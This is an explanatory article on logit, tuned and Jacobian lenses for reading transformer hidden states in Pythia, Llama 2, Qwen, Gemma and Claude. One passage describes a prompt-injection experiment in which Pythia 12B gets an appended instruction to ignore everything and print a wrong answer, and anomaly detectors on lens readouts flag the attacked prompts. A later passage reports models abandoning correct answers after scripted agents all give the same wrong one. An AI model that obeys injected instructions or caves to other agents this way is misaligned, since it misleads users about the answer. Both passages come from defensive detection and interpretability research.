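*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile, with the data in the same order, so the data can't explain differences between the models. It also published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, so anyone can apply a lens at different stages of training. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B has the same architecture, training data and training code, but is not officially part of the suite.

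Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia untied embeddings because earlier work suggested this would help interpretability research. Pythia's embeddings are untied, so the calculation that explained why BLOOM's lens returns the input token before the first layer doesn't apply to it. Pythia 160M has the same depth, width and number of non-embedding parameters as GPT-Neo 125M and OPT 125M. The lens gives mostly gibberish on one of those two and often repeats the input on the other, so a model's dimensions alone don't determine how readable it is.

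### Perplexity by layer and model size

Belrose and colleagues measured both lenses on held-out text from the Pile, the kind of text these models were trained on. They published the results as curves, without a table of values. The tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer and every model size, and its perplexity varied less between models.

The models differ in size as well as in their random initial weights, so the curves can't show how much of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. But both lenses read the same hidden states, so if the models look more alike through the tuned lens, some of the differences under the logit lens must come from the readout. This is plausible because the training loss depends only on the final output, so different models can use different coordinates in their middle layers. A model with worse logit lens perplexity than another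 in its middle layers may therefore encode an equally good prediction there.

The tuned lens results don't seem to depend much on the training text either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a new tuned lens for Pythia on a different web corpus with a different optimiser. The new lens's layer-by-layer profiles correlated with those from EleutherAI's published lens at 0.94 to 0.99.

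Belrose and colleagues also compared the two lenses in a prompt injection experiment. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability of each possible answer at every layer and fitted two standard anomaly detectors to the records from normal prompts. The score below is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

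| Task | Detector | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Isolation forest | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| BoolQ | Local outlier factor | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Local outlier factor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science questions) | Isolation forest | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The logit lens did worse than the tuned lens on most tasks but was still useful, and it did better on SciQ. These scores don't show that its readouts made sense, because a detector can work as long as the readouts change under attack, even if they are gibberish. A simpler method that used the middle layer's hidden states without any lens matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks.

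### Comparing layers by their covariance

To look for drift, Belrose and colleagues compared the statistics of Pythia 12B's hidden states at different layers. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the states over many tokens. Its entries record how strongly each pair of the 5,120 dimensions varies together, and its diagonal contains the variance of each dimension. They then compared the matrices $A$ and $B$ of every two layers by their Frobenius cosine similarity:

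$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\lVert B\rVert_F}=\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, with each written out as one long list of numbers. Doubling all the states at one layer doesn't change it, which matters because the typical length of a hidden state varies with depth. For covariance matrices, the result ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 when the two layers' states vary in completely separate directions.

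A dimension with very high variance can dominate this measure. Take three imaginary layers with three dimensions each, in which no two dimensions vary together:

| | Variance of dimension 1 | Variance of dimension 2 | Variance of dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Layer C | 1 | 3 | 100 |

The outlier in dimension 3 lowers the similarity between layers A and B from 1 to 0.33 and raises the similarity between B and C from 0.6 to 0.9996. It makes A and B look very different although they are otherwise identical, and it hides a real difference between B and C.

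Pythia 12B has the same problem. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. When Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them, but the last layer's covariance often differed sharply from those of the layers before it.

Smooth drift could explain why a lens works near the top of a network and fails lower down. Suppose each layer rotated the direction encoding a word by 3 degrees in the same plane. The direction's cosine similarity between neighbouring layers would be 0.999, but over 30 layers it would turn by 90 degrees, so a readout built for the last layer would not detect it 30 layers earlier. The 2020 post described a hypothetical network that scrambles its coordinates at every layer. Gradual drift is less contrived, because each layer only has to produce something the next one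 can use.

The covariance alone can't prove that this happens. A layer that strengthens one feature changes the covariance without changing how anything is encoded. And if all dimensions had equal variance and were uncorrelated, any rotation of the states would leave the covariance unchanged.

### What the outliers could do to a readout

Belrose and colleagues suggest that outlier dimensions could make the logit lens's perplexity misleadingly high if the lens relies on their presence or absence. They don't identify the two dimensions that appear at layer 4. These may be what other researchers call massive activations, single entries of a hidden state that are thousands of times larger than the typical entry. Massive activations tend to occur at the first token of a text or at punctuation marks.

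Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured massive activations across Pythia models. The ratio of the largest entry to the median reached 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 83 in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. Massive activations were much larger in the middle layers than in the first one to three layers and the last one or two. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in Pythia 160M they also arise in early layers, and the residual stream then carries them through the network. This resembles the covariance results, in which outliers appear at layer 4 and there is an abrupt change at the end, but neither paper checks whether the dimensions are the same.

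If they are, most readouts may be unaffected. One entry of 2,000 standard deviations, at one position in 2,048, would raise its dimension's variance to about 2,000 times the normal level. It could dominate the covariance matrix even if the other 2,047 positions were normal. At the affected position, however, the final normalisation would divide every entry by a much larger number. With 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation of the entries would rise from 1 to about 28, so the other entries would contribute about 1/28 as much to the logits.

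The last layer has a different kind of outlier, which affects most positions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of values in its layer. Pythia 12B had 36 of these in its last layer, and most were not outliers in earlier layers. Setting all 36 to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Keeping only those 36 gave an accuracy of 4.7%, mostly from predicting very common words such as "the" and "a".

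Together, these dimensions add about 5 to the logits of the common words they favour, even where another word is right. This multiplies the odds of "the" over a word that gets no boost by about 150, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when "the" is wrong. A readout from a middle layer would lack much of this boost, so it would tend to underrate common words. The tuned lens can compensate with its learned vector, which fits the finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that frequent tokens lead the tuned lens's early guesses but not the logit lens's.

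Some of the change at the last layer may come from the final normalisation instead. Macocco and colleagues found that its learned scaling and shift help produce the outliers, which implies that they measured the last layer after normalising it. The logit lens applies the same scaling and shift at every depth, so it would add that part of the boost at earlier layers too.

### Moving a trained readout between layers

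Belrose and colleagues tested drift more directly by applying each layer's trained correction to every other layer's states in Pythia 12B. They defined the transfer penalty as the cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of layer $\ell$'s tuned lens on states from layer $\ell'$, minus its loss on layer $\ell$'s own states. The penalty was low between nearby layers, so a readout that works at one layer generally works a few layers away.

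Over all pairs of layers, the rank correlation between the transfer penalty and the covariance similarity was −0.78. The penalty for using one layer's readout on another was usually larger when their covariances differed more. This supports the idea that the covariances reflect a real change in encoding. But both quantities also depend on how far apart the layers are, so the correlation doesn't show that the covariance reflects the particular changes that make a readout work less well on another layer.

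The penalty was larger when a tuned lens was trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions and tested on one without them than in the reverse case. Outliers may be part of the explanation, but some asymmetry would appear without them because the penalty is measured from the lens's loss on the layer where it was trained. The layers without outliers are the earliest ones, where even a perfectly fitted readout predicts worse. A late layer's lens therefore starts from a low loss and is tested on states that contain less of the answer, which increases its penalty, while the opposite holds for an early layer's lens.

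### Two tests of gradual refinement

Drift complicates the 2020 picture of a guess that improves layer by layer, because a readout can change even if only the encoding of the guess has changed. The two tests on Pythia 6.9B mentioned earlier examine the layers' updates without comparing lens plots.

The first test follows an argument that Jastrzębski and colleagues had made in 2017 for image classifiers. Write $\mathcal L(h)$ for the loss if the model's output step decoded the hidden state $h$ directly. If each update is small, the final loss is approximately

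$$\mathcal L(h_L)\approx\mathcal L(h_\ell)+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Big\langle F_k(h_{k-1}),\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L(h_{k-1})}{\partial h_{k-1}}\Big\rangle .$$

Each term is the inner product of a layer's update with the gradient, which points in the direction of increasing loss. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours negative terms, meaning updates that point against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's term was negative at least 95% of the time.

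But the cosine similarities were at most 0.05 in absolute value. Even an update at that limit has only 0.25% of its squared length along the gradient, and the test doesn't measure what the rest does. The rest could prepare information for later layers or other positions, or change the encoding.

The test also treats all the positions in a sequence as one long vector. An update could therefore have a negative similarity overall while making the prediction worse at many positions. A layer could also pass the test by adding nearly the same vector at every position, such as one that raises the probability of common words. The result supports the claim that layers tend to reduce the error on average, but it doesn't show that the prediction of a particular word improves at every layer.

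In the second test, removing any single layer except the first barely raised the loss. Most layers can evidently use a state that skipped the previous layer, so neighbouring layers must encode information in similar ways. The exception fits the evidence from the smallest GPT-2 that much of the token's embedding happens in the first layer.

A model can tolerate the deletion of one layer even if its representation drifts a great deal across layers. In the example of a direction that turns by 3 degrees per layer, skipping a layer gives the next one an error of only 3 degrees, but a lens reading 30 layers from the end is off by 90 degrees. The test also does not show that most layers contribute little, because other layers may compensate for the missing one, and an average over many tokens can hide a few predictions that depended on it.

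So neither test rules out sudden changes at individual positions. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) describes the wider literature as inconclusive, with some studies finding gradual refinement and others finding that a few layers contribute disproportionately and produce abrupt decisions.

### Reading Pythia during training

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers study when these patterns develop during training. Belrose and colleagues used 143 of them to compare the depth at which Pythia 12B settles on an answer with how long the model took to learn it. More recent work shows that lens readings from early checkpoints need particular care because the unembedding matrix is still changing.

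He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this at the last layer. There, the logit of token $v$ is $h\cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the normalised hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. With $h'$ and $w'_v$ for the same two vectors at a later checkpoint, the change in the logit splits into a part due to the hidden state and a part due to the matrix:

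$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v) .$$

A rising logit may therefore reflect a better hidden state, a better matrix, or both. For example, at training step 1,000, Pythia 1B's hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" favours "is" when decoded with that step's matrix, but "are" when decoded with the finished model's matrix.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's unembedding matrix reorganises mainly between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia 6.9B's last hidden state could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Someone using only the logit lens could easily conclude that the model grasped agreement later than it did. After the reorganisation, each checkpoint's own matrix, or a neighbouring checkpoint's, decoded its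 states best.

Using the finished matrix for every checkpoint doesn't fully solve the problem. At step 1,000, it raised Pythia 1B's accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues rotated the finished matrix to match the orientation of the step 1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the finished matrix's coordinates, which can differ from those the model uses at an earlier checkpoint.

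In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each layer of Pythia 12B is to the last one at several training checkpoints. Early in training, similarity rose roughly in a straight line with depth, but by the end it stayed low through the middle layers. They conclude that training concentrates decisions in the final layers, which makes it riskier to save time by stopping the computation early.

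Drift could produce the same curve, because their comparison includes no trained correction between layers. The middle layers could hold good predictions in coordinates that differ more and more from those of the last layer. Outliers may also contribute. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found no massive activations at the start of training. Those in the middle layers kept growing until the end of training, while those in the shallowest and deepest layers usually peaked early and then shrank.

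The way the last layer favors common words also changes during training. At step 500, Pythia 12B overpredicted words such as "the" and "of", although Macocco and colleagues found only one outlier dimension at that step. By step 4,000 there were 38. Removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000, 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 points in the finished model. The logit lens may therefore underrate common words by different amounts at different checkpoints, even where the middle layers have not changed.

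## Llama and later models

Belrose and colleagues also tested Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's original LLaMA 13B. They compared the plain logit lens, a tuned lens trained for Vicuna, and a tuned lens trained for LLaMA. The LLaMA lens kept its own trained corrections but used Vicuna's unembedding matrix. They trained both tuned lenses on text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. They then measured each readout's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output on RedPajama text and on conversations from an Anthropic dataset.

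Even the lens trained on LLaMA did substantially better than the plain lens. On the conversations, it did not differ significantly from the lens trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse, or 1.2 bits for a four-byte token, which isn't trivial. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the middle layers' encoding much less than it already differed from the last layer's, so most of the plain lens's error on Vicuna must come from LLaMA's original training.

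### One factual prompt in Llama 2

A forum post gives a more concrete picture of the next generation. Panickssery (2023), in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, ran the plain lens on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". With the layers numbered from 0 to 31, the readouts at the last token developed as follows:

- After the first layer, the top token was "nt", which often follows "is" in text (as in "isn't").
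- At layer 11, words for "city" appeared, including "Metropol" and the Cyrillic "град". English words related to the prompt followed at layer 14.
- "Berlin" appeared at layer 19. Its probability then rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24.
- From layer 24 to the output, "Berlin" lost some probability to other continuations, such as "a", "the" and "home".

This resembles the trend in GPT-2, though again on a single prompt. Panickssery also found that the readouts helped in choosing where to intervene. Mixing in attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at layer 14, where the English context words first appeared, made the model continue with "the city of Paris". The same intervention at layer 13 produced "the most popular city in the world". This comparison covers only two neighbouring layers, and Panickssery tuned the intervention's strength by hand, so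 it is only weak evidence that the best layer for intervening is the one where the context words first become readable.

The post also decodes the output of each attention sublayer by itself. At layer 24, the decoded tokens often included countries or cuisines, even for prompts such as "My favorite dish to eat is". These readouts need more careful interpretation than those of a whole hidden state, because the final normalisation enlarges a small update to the length of a full state. A sublayer's output can therefore decode to a clear list of countries while barely affecting the prediction.

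### The English phase in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the plain lens to test whether Llama 2 passes through English when it works in another language. About 90% of its training text is English. They tested all three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

1. In the translation task, the prompt gives four foreign words with their translations, then a fifth word without one.
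2. In the repetition task, the model has to copy a word in the same language.
3. In the cloze task, it has to fill a gap in a sentence that describes the missing word.

Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer. For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, which let them compare the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English versions.

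On the translation and cloze tasks, neither version had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, and the Chinese word overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. The results were similar for all three sizes. For translation into Chinese by the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

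| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rising to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so readouts in the first phase are close to uniform. In GPT-Neo, by contrast, the lens gave high probability to unrelated tokens, and in BLOOM it gave high probability to the input token. A plot of top-1 tokens can't show this difference, because some token always ranks first, however small its lead. Wendler and colleagues therefore colour their plots by entropy. Their figures come only from these prompts, and the first half of Llama 2 may give lower-entropy readouts on ordinary text.

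Token energy compares the direction of a hidden state with the directions that the unembedding matrix can read. With $w_v$ for token $v$'s vector in that matrix,

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{average of }\cos^2(h,w_v)\text{ over all tokens}}{\text{average of }\cos^2(w_u,w_v)\text{ over all pairs of tokens}} .$$

A hidden state that pointed the same way as a typical token vector would score about 100%. If a hidden state scores 20%, its average squared cosine with the token vectors is 4% of a typical token vector's.

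The middle phase can combine low energy with confident readouts because of the lengths of the vectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model, normalised hidden states have a length of about 90, before the learned scaling, and token vectors have an average length of 1.52. A logit is therefore roughly 138 times the cosine between the two. If one token had a cosine of 0.1 and all the others were at right angles to the state, that token would get a probability of 97%, even though its direction would account for just 1% of the state's squared length. The readout can therefore clearly show "flower" even when most of the state lies in other directions.

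For this reason, Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English and back. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because of the training data. On this view, the last layers turn a concept into a word of the target language and discard information that the next token doesn't need. The lens results are consistent with both this account and a more literal translation step, since in either case the lens would rank the English word highest in the middle layers.

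The repetition task complicates both accounts. Copying a word shouldn't require English, but in German, French and Russian, the probability of the English word still tended to rise first. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose at the same time as that of the English word, or sooner. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is partly responsible, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

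The tuned lens would have been the wrong tool for this study. It is trained to match the model's final output, which was not in English here, so it could have learned to turn an English reading into a Chinese one.

### Normalisation, embeddings and capped logits

The lens formula also works for newer models, but several design differences can make a readout wrong if the software doesn't account for them. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm instead of GPT-2's LayerNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of a hidden state can change the readout. Gemma 2 and 3 store the learned scaling minus 1, so a program that multiplies by the stored numbers directly will get the wrong vector. Calling the model's own normalisation is therefore safer than rewriting it.

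Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings depends on its family and sometimes on its size. Gemma ties them, as GPT-2 does, but Llama 2 doesn't. Qwen2.5 ties them in models of up to 3 billion parameters but not in those of 7 billion or more. Llama 3.2 ties them at 1 and 3 billion parameters, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 doesn't. Code that uses the input embeddings for the readout can therefore work on a small model and fail on a larger one in the same family. A difference in readability between two sizes may also be due to tying rather than size.

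Gemma also multiplies each embedding by the square root of the hidden dimension before the first layer. The final normalisation removes this factor when the lens decodes the embedding alone. But an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less, so the input token could remain visible in the lens's output through more layers.

Gemma 2 also caps its output logits, replacing each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which brings the tokens' probabilities closer together. For example, logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, so the first token goes from being about 22,000 times as likely as the second to about 214 times as likely. The cap changes KL divergence, entropy and perplexity, but not top-1 tokens or ranks, because it keeps the logits in the same order.

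### Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma

Newer models were harder to study partly because software was lacking. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) presents a toolkit that supports Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, because in Wang's view existing tools did not go beyond GPT-2 and early Llama models. The toolkit can decode each layer at four points. But the paper's only example is Llama-2-7B completing "The capital of France is", and it doesn't measure how well the lens works on the newly supported families. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) states that existing implementations are practical only below roughly 10 billion parameters, since they typically need several passes or run on a single GPU. The lens can be applied to larger models with more effort, as the 2024 study of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows.

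*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* compares GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, in sizes from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read short family stories that end with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". At each layer, the paper adds up the probabilities that the plain lens gives to 14 family words, including "grandson" and "aunt".

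In every model, this total became very high from around two thirds of the way through the layers. The depth was fairly consistent within model families. The total became high earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, and it rose and fell unevenly in the Pythia models. It counts any family word, right or wrong, so the result shows when the lens can identify what kind of word comes next, which is an easier test than identifying the answer itself. The result also covers only one kind of text.

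A worked example in *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the plain lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The example shows layers from 15 upward. In the lower of these, the top tokens include "been", "not" and "a", which are reasonable continuations of "has" and not just repeats of the input. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

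*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* comes closest to measuring agreement with the final output. It tested Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken commands and accepted a match anywhere in the top three tokens. The table puts these results on a common scale, with approximate depths.

| Model | Layers | First clear result in the plain lens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | "Berlin" appears | 60% |
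| Llama-2-70B | 80 | English version of the answer leads | 50% |
| Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | varies | family words dominate | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | "spider" and "legs" appear | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | agreement starts climbing from 40% towards 100% | 75% |

In all the models in the table, the plain lens first gave a clear result in the second half of the network, so a blank or confusing readout from an earlier layer does not mean something is wrong with the model. The table does not rank the families by readability, because each row uses a different test and some rows use only one prompt.

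Besides making the leading answer clearer, the last layers of newer models can also lower the probability of possible answers. "Berlin" lost probability there in Llama 2, and the total probability of family words dipped in almost all the models on the story task. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest chains of relationships. Its accuracy was as high as 50% in intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line. The researchers think this may partly reflect the prompt, which lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

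*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a stronger claim about Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. It tested 12 models on how often a letter occurs in a word, with answers of 1, 2 or 3, and found accuracies close to the 33% expected from guessing. It concludes that the models often compute the right count, but that the last two layers then suppress it, chiefly through their feed-forward networks. Lens readouts alone would be weak evidence for this, because a middle layer that always favoured "2" would be right on a third of the prompts, and each of those could look like a case where the model found the right answer and later suppressed it. The paper's case depends more on activation patching and on trained classifiers that can recover letter counts from the hidden states.

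### The Jacobian lens

The plain lens skips the later layers, and the tuned lens replaces them with a substitute trained to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens, from the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates how a small change to a hidden state would, on average, affect the final hidden states.

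Suppose that the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes by a tiny vector $\delta$. The later layers pass this change on to the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. For a small enough change, each effect is approximately a matrix multiplied by $\delta$. This matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text sequences, which gives one matrix per layer:

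$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] .$$

The readout then uses the model's own final steps, with vectors written as columns:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

The plain lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. For a single position, differentiating the layer equation shows what that leaves out:

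$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}=I+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial F_k(h_{k-1})}{\partial h_\ell} .$$

The sum describes how the later layers respond to the hidden state. If those layers rotate its coordinates, the Jacobian contains the rotation. The Jacobian lens would therefore work equally well on the 2020 post's hypothetical network, which behaves like GPT-2 but scrambles its vectors at every layer.

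The Jacobian lens doesn't correct for constant updates. In the four-token toy model, each update is a fixed vector, so its derivative is zero and $J_\ell=I$. The Jacobian lens would therefore give the same wrong readouts as the plain lens, with "ran" first after layers 1 and 2. The tuned lens could correct them by learning the missing constant.

Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the way the model uses the concept in one context. The average includes later positions, so a word can also rank highly when the model might say it later but is unlikely to say it next. The researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

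### What the lenses recover in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the plain, tuned and Jacobian lenses mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was small for multi-step facts and word associations but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last. Counting a success at any layer favours a lens that is readable at more layers, as the Jacobian lens was designed to be.

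On one multi-step prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The plain lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but it gave fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards and ranked "Mars" lower.

None of the lenses gave meaningful readouts in the first third of the model. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate concepts, while the plain lens mostly did not. The plain lens became useful from about 62%, and the readouts of all three lenses agreed in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues still call the plain lens very useful in practice, since it shows much of the same content where it works.

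The lenses rank differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence from the final output than even the plain lens through most of the network. Researchers therefore have little reason to prefer the Jacobian lens for studying when a prediction forms, though they do have reason to prefer it for studying unstated intermediate steps.

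In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the plain lens came from the constant vector. Adding the same vector to every hidden state makes the average predicted token frequencies more accurate but recovers nothing about the particular input. Lower perplexity in an early layer therefore does not by itself show that the layer holds a better prediction than the one the plain lens reads out.

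### Results on open models

On the Gemma 3 spider prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" from layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, about five layers earlier than with the plain lens. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a larger test on four open models, using questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The model first answered alone, then answered again after scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. Just before the second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the middle step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 tokens.

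The table covers cases where the model went along with the others. Each score is the share of readouts with the correct intermediate step in the top 100, minus the share for an unrelated control.

| Model | Layers read (numbered from 0) | Jacobian lens | Plain lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

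For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03, so its advantage there was negligible.

These gaps exaggerate how much the plain lens misses. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had done better than the plain lens on separate development questions. An earlier selection rule, which ignored the plain lens, had picked only layer 62, where the two lenses did equally well. Gemma gives a fairer comparison because its layers came from that earlier rule. The two lenses scored 0.82 and 0.78 when Gemma answered alone, and the large gap appeared only after it had given in.

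Without the cut-off at 100 tokens, the plain lens ranked the right middle step above the control about as clearly as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more clearly in Gemma. The plain readout therefore often contained the information, but too far down the list for someone looking at the top few tokens to notice.

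## Why some model families are readable and others are not

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the lens works on GPT-2. One is that each layer only adds to its input, so it can easily learn to pass that input on unchanged, and training tends to keep the coordinates of the hidden state the same unless changing them lowers the loss.

The other reason is weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights during training. Suppose a model has to raise a token's score by 1, and the score rises in proportion to a weight. If one layer produces the whole increase, it needs a weight of 1, and the penalty is 1. If 48 layers contribute equally, each needs a weight of 1/48, and the total penalty is 48 × (1/48)², or 1/48. Spreading the increase over many layers lowers the penalty, so the prediction should build up gradually.

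Together, the two reasons make training unlikely to produce the post's hypothetical network, which does GPT-2's computation but rotates its vectors at every layer. On this account, the lens works on GPT-2 because of how people build and train transformers, and predicting text doesn't require it to work.

### Rotations in real transformers

*SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, proves that a transformer's output can stay exactly the same when every hidden state is multiplied by the same rotation matrix $Q$. The parts of the model that write to the hidden state can write rotated vectors, and the parts that read it can undo the rotation first. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because it divides a vector by a number proportional to its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to remove outliers before running a model with 4-bit numbers.

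But using the same rotation everywhere doesn't defeat the lens, because the unembedding matrix is one of the parts that undo it. If one first folds the learned scaling into the matrix,

$$\text{norm}(hQ)\,(Q^\top W_U)=\text{norm}(h)\,QQ^\top W_U=\text{norm}(h)\,W_U .$$

The lens fails only if a middle layer's coordinates differ from the last layer's. SliceGPT does create such differences, because it chooses a separate rotation for each layer to line up the hidden states with their directions of greatest variance. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), this requires an extra matrix on the shortcut between layers, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. (With LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, the rotation must also preserve the direction in which all entries are equal.)

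An ordinary layer could imitate a rotation only by adding the difference between the rotated vector and the original. For a turn by an angle θ, that difference is 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the vector, or 1.41 times for 90 degrees. The layer also receives only a normalised copy of the hidden state, which doesn't preserve the original's length. But Heimersheim notes that σ doesn't vary much between runs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, so using a typical length would usually be about right.

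Weight decay discourages sudden rotations much more than slow ones. If the penalty grows with the square of the update's length, it is 2 units for a single 90-degree turn but 0.08 in total for thirty 3-degree turns. The 2020 explanation is therefore a good reason to expect neighbouring layers to share coordinates, but a weaker reason to expect layer 10 to share them with layer 48.

### Three failures in the toy model

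The toy model with the four-token vocabulary shows how a readout can change while the output token stays the same. In the first context, its state after layer 2 is (1, 2, 3), which the lens decodes as "ran". Suppose a second context produces (−1, 3, 1), which decodes as "sat". The last layer adds (0, 3, 0) to both, and the model outputs "sat" with a probability of 0.85 in the first context and 0.88 in the second.

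Now change what layer 2 writes in one of three ways:

- The rotation moves each entry one place along, so that (a, b, c) becomes (c, a, b).
- The offset adds 6 to the first entry.
- The oversized coordinate multiplies the first entry by 20.

In each case, the last layer undoes the change and then adds (0, 3, 0) as before.

| Version | State and top-1 token, first context | State and top-1 token, second context | Last layer's update, first context | Last layer's update, second context |
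|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, 3): ran, 0.89 | (−1, 3, 1): sat, 0.85 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Rotation | (3, 1, 2): cat, 0.85 | (1, −1, 3): ran, 0.89 | (−2, 4, 1) | (−2, 7, −2) |
| Offset | (7, 2, 3): cat, 0.88 | (5, 3, 1): cat, 0.72 | (−6, 3, 0) | (−6, 3, 0) |
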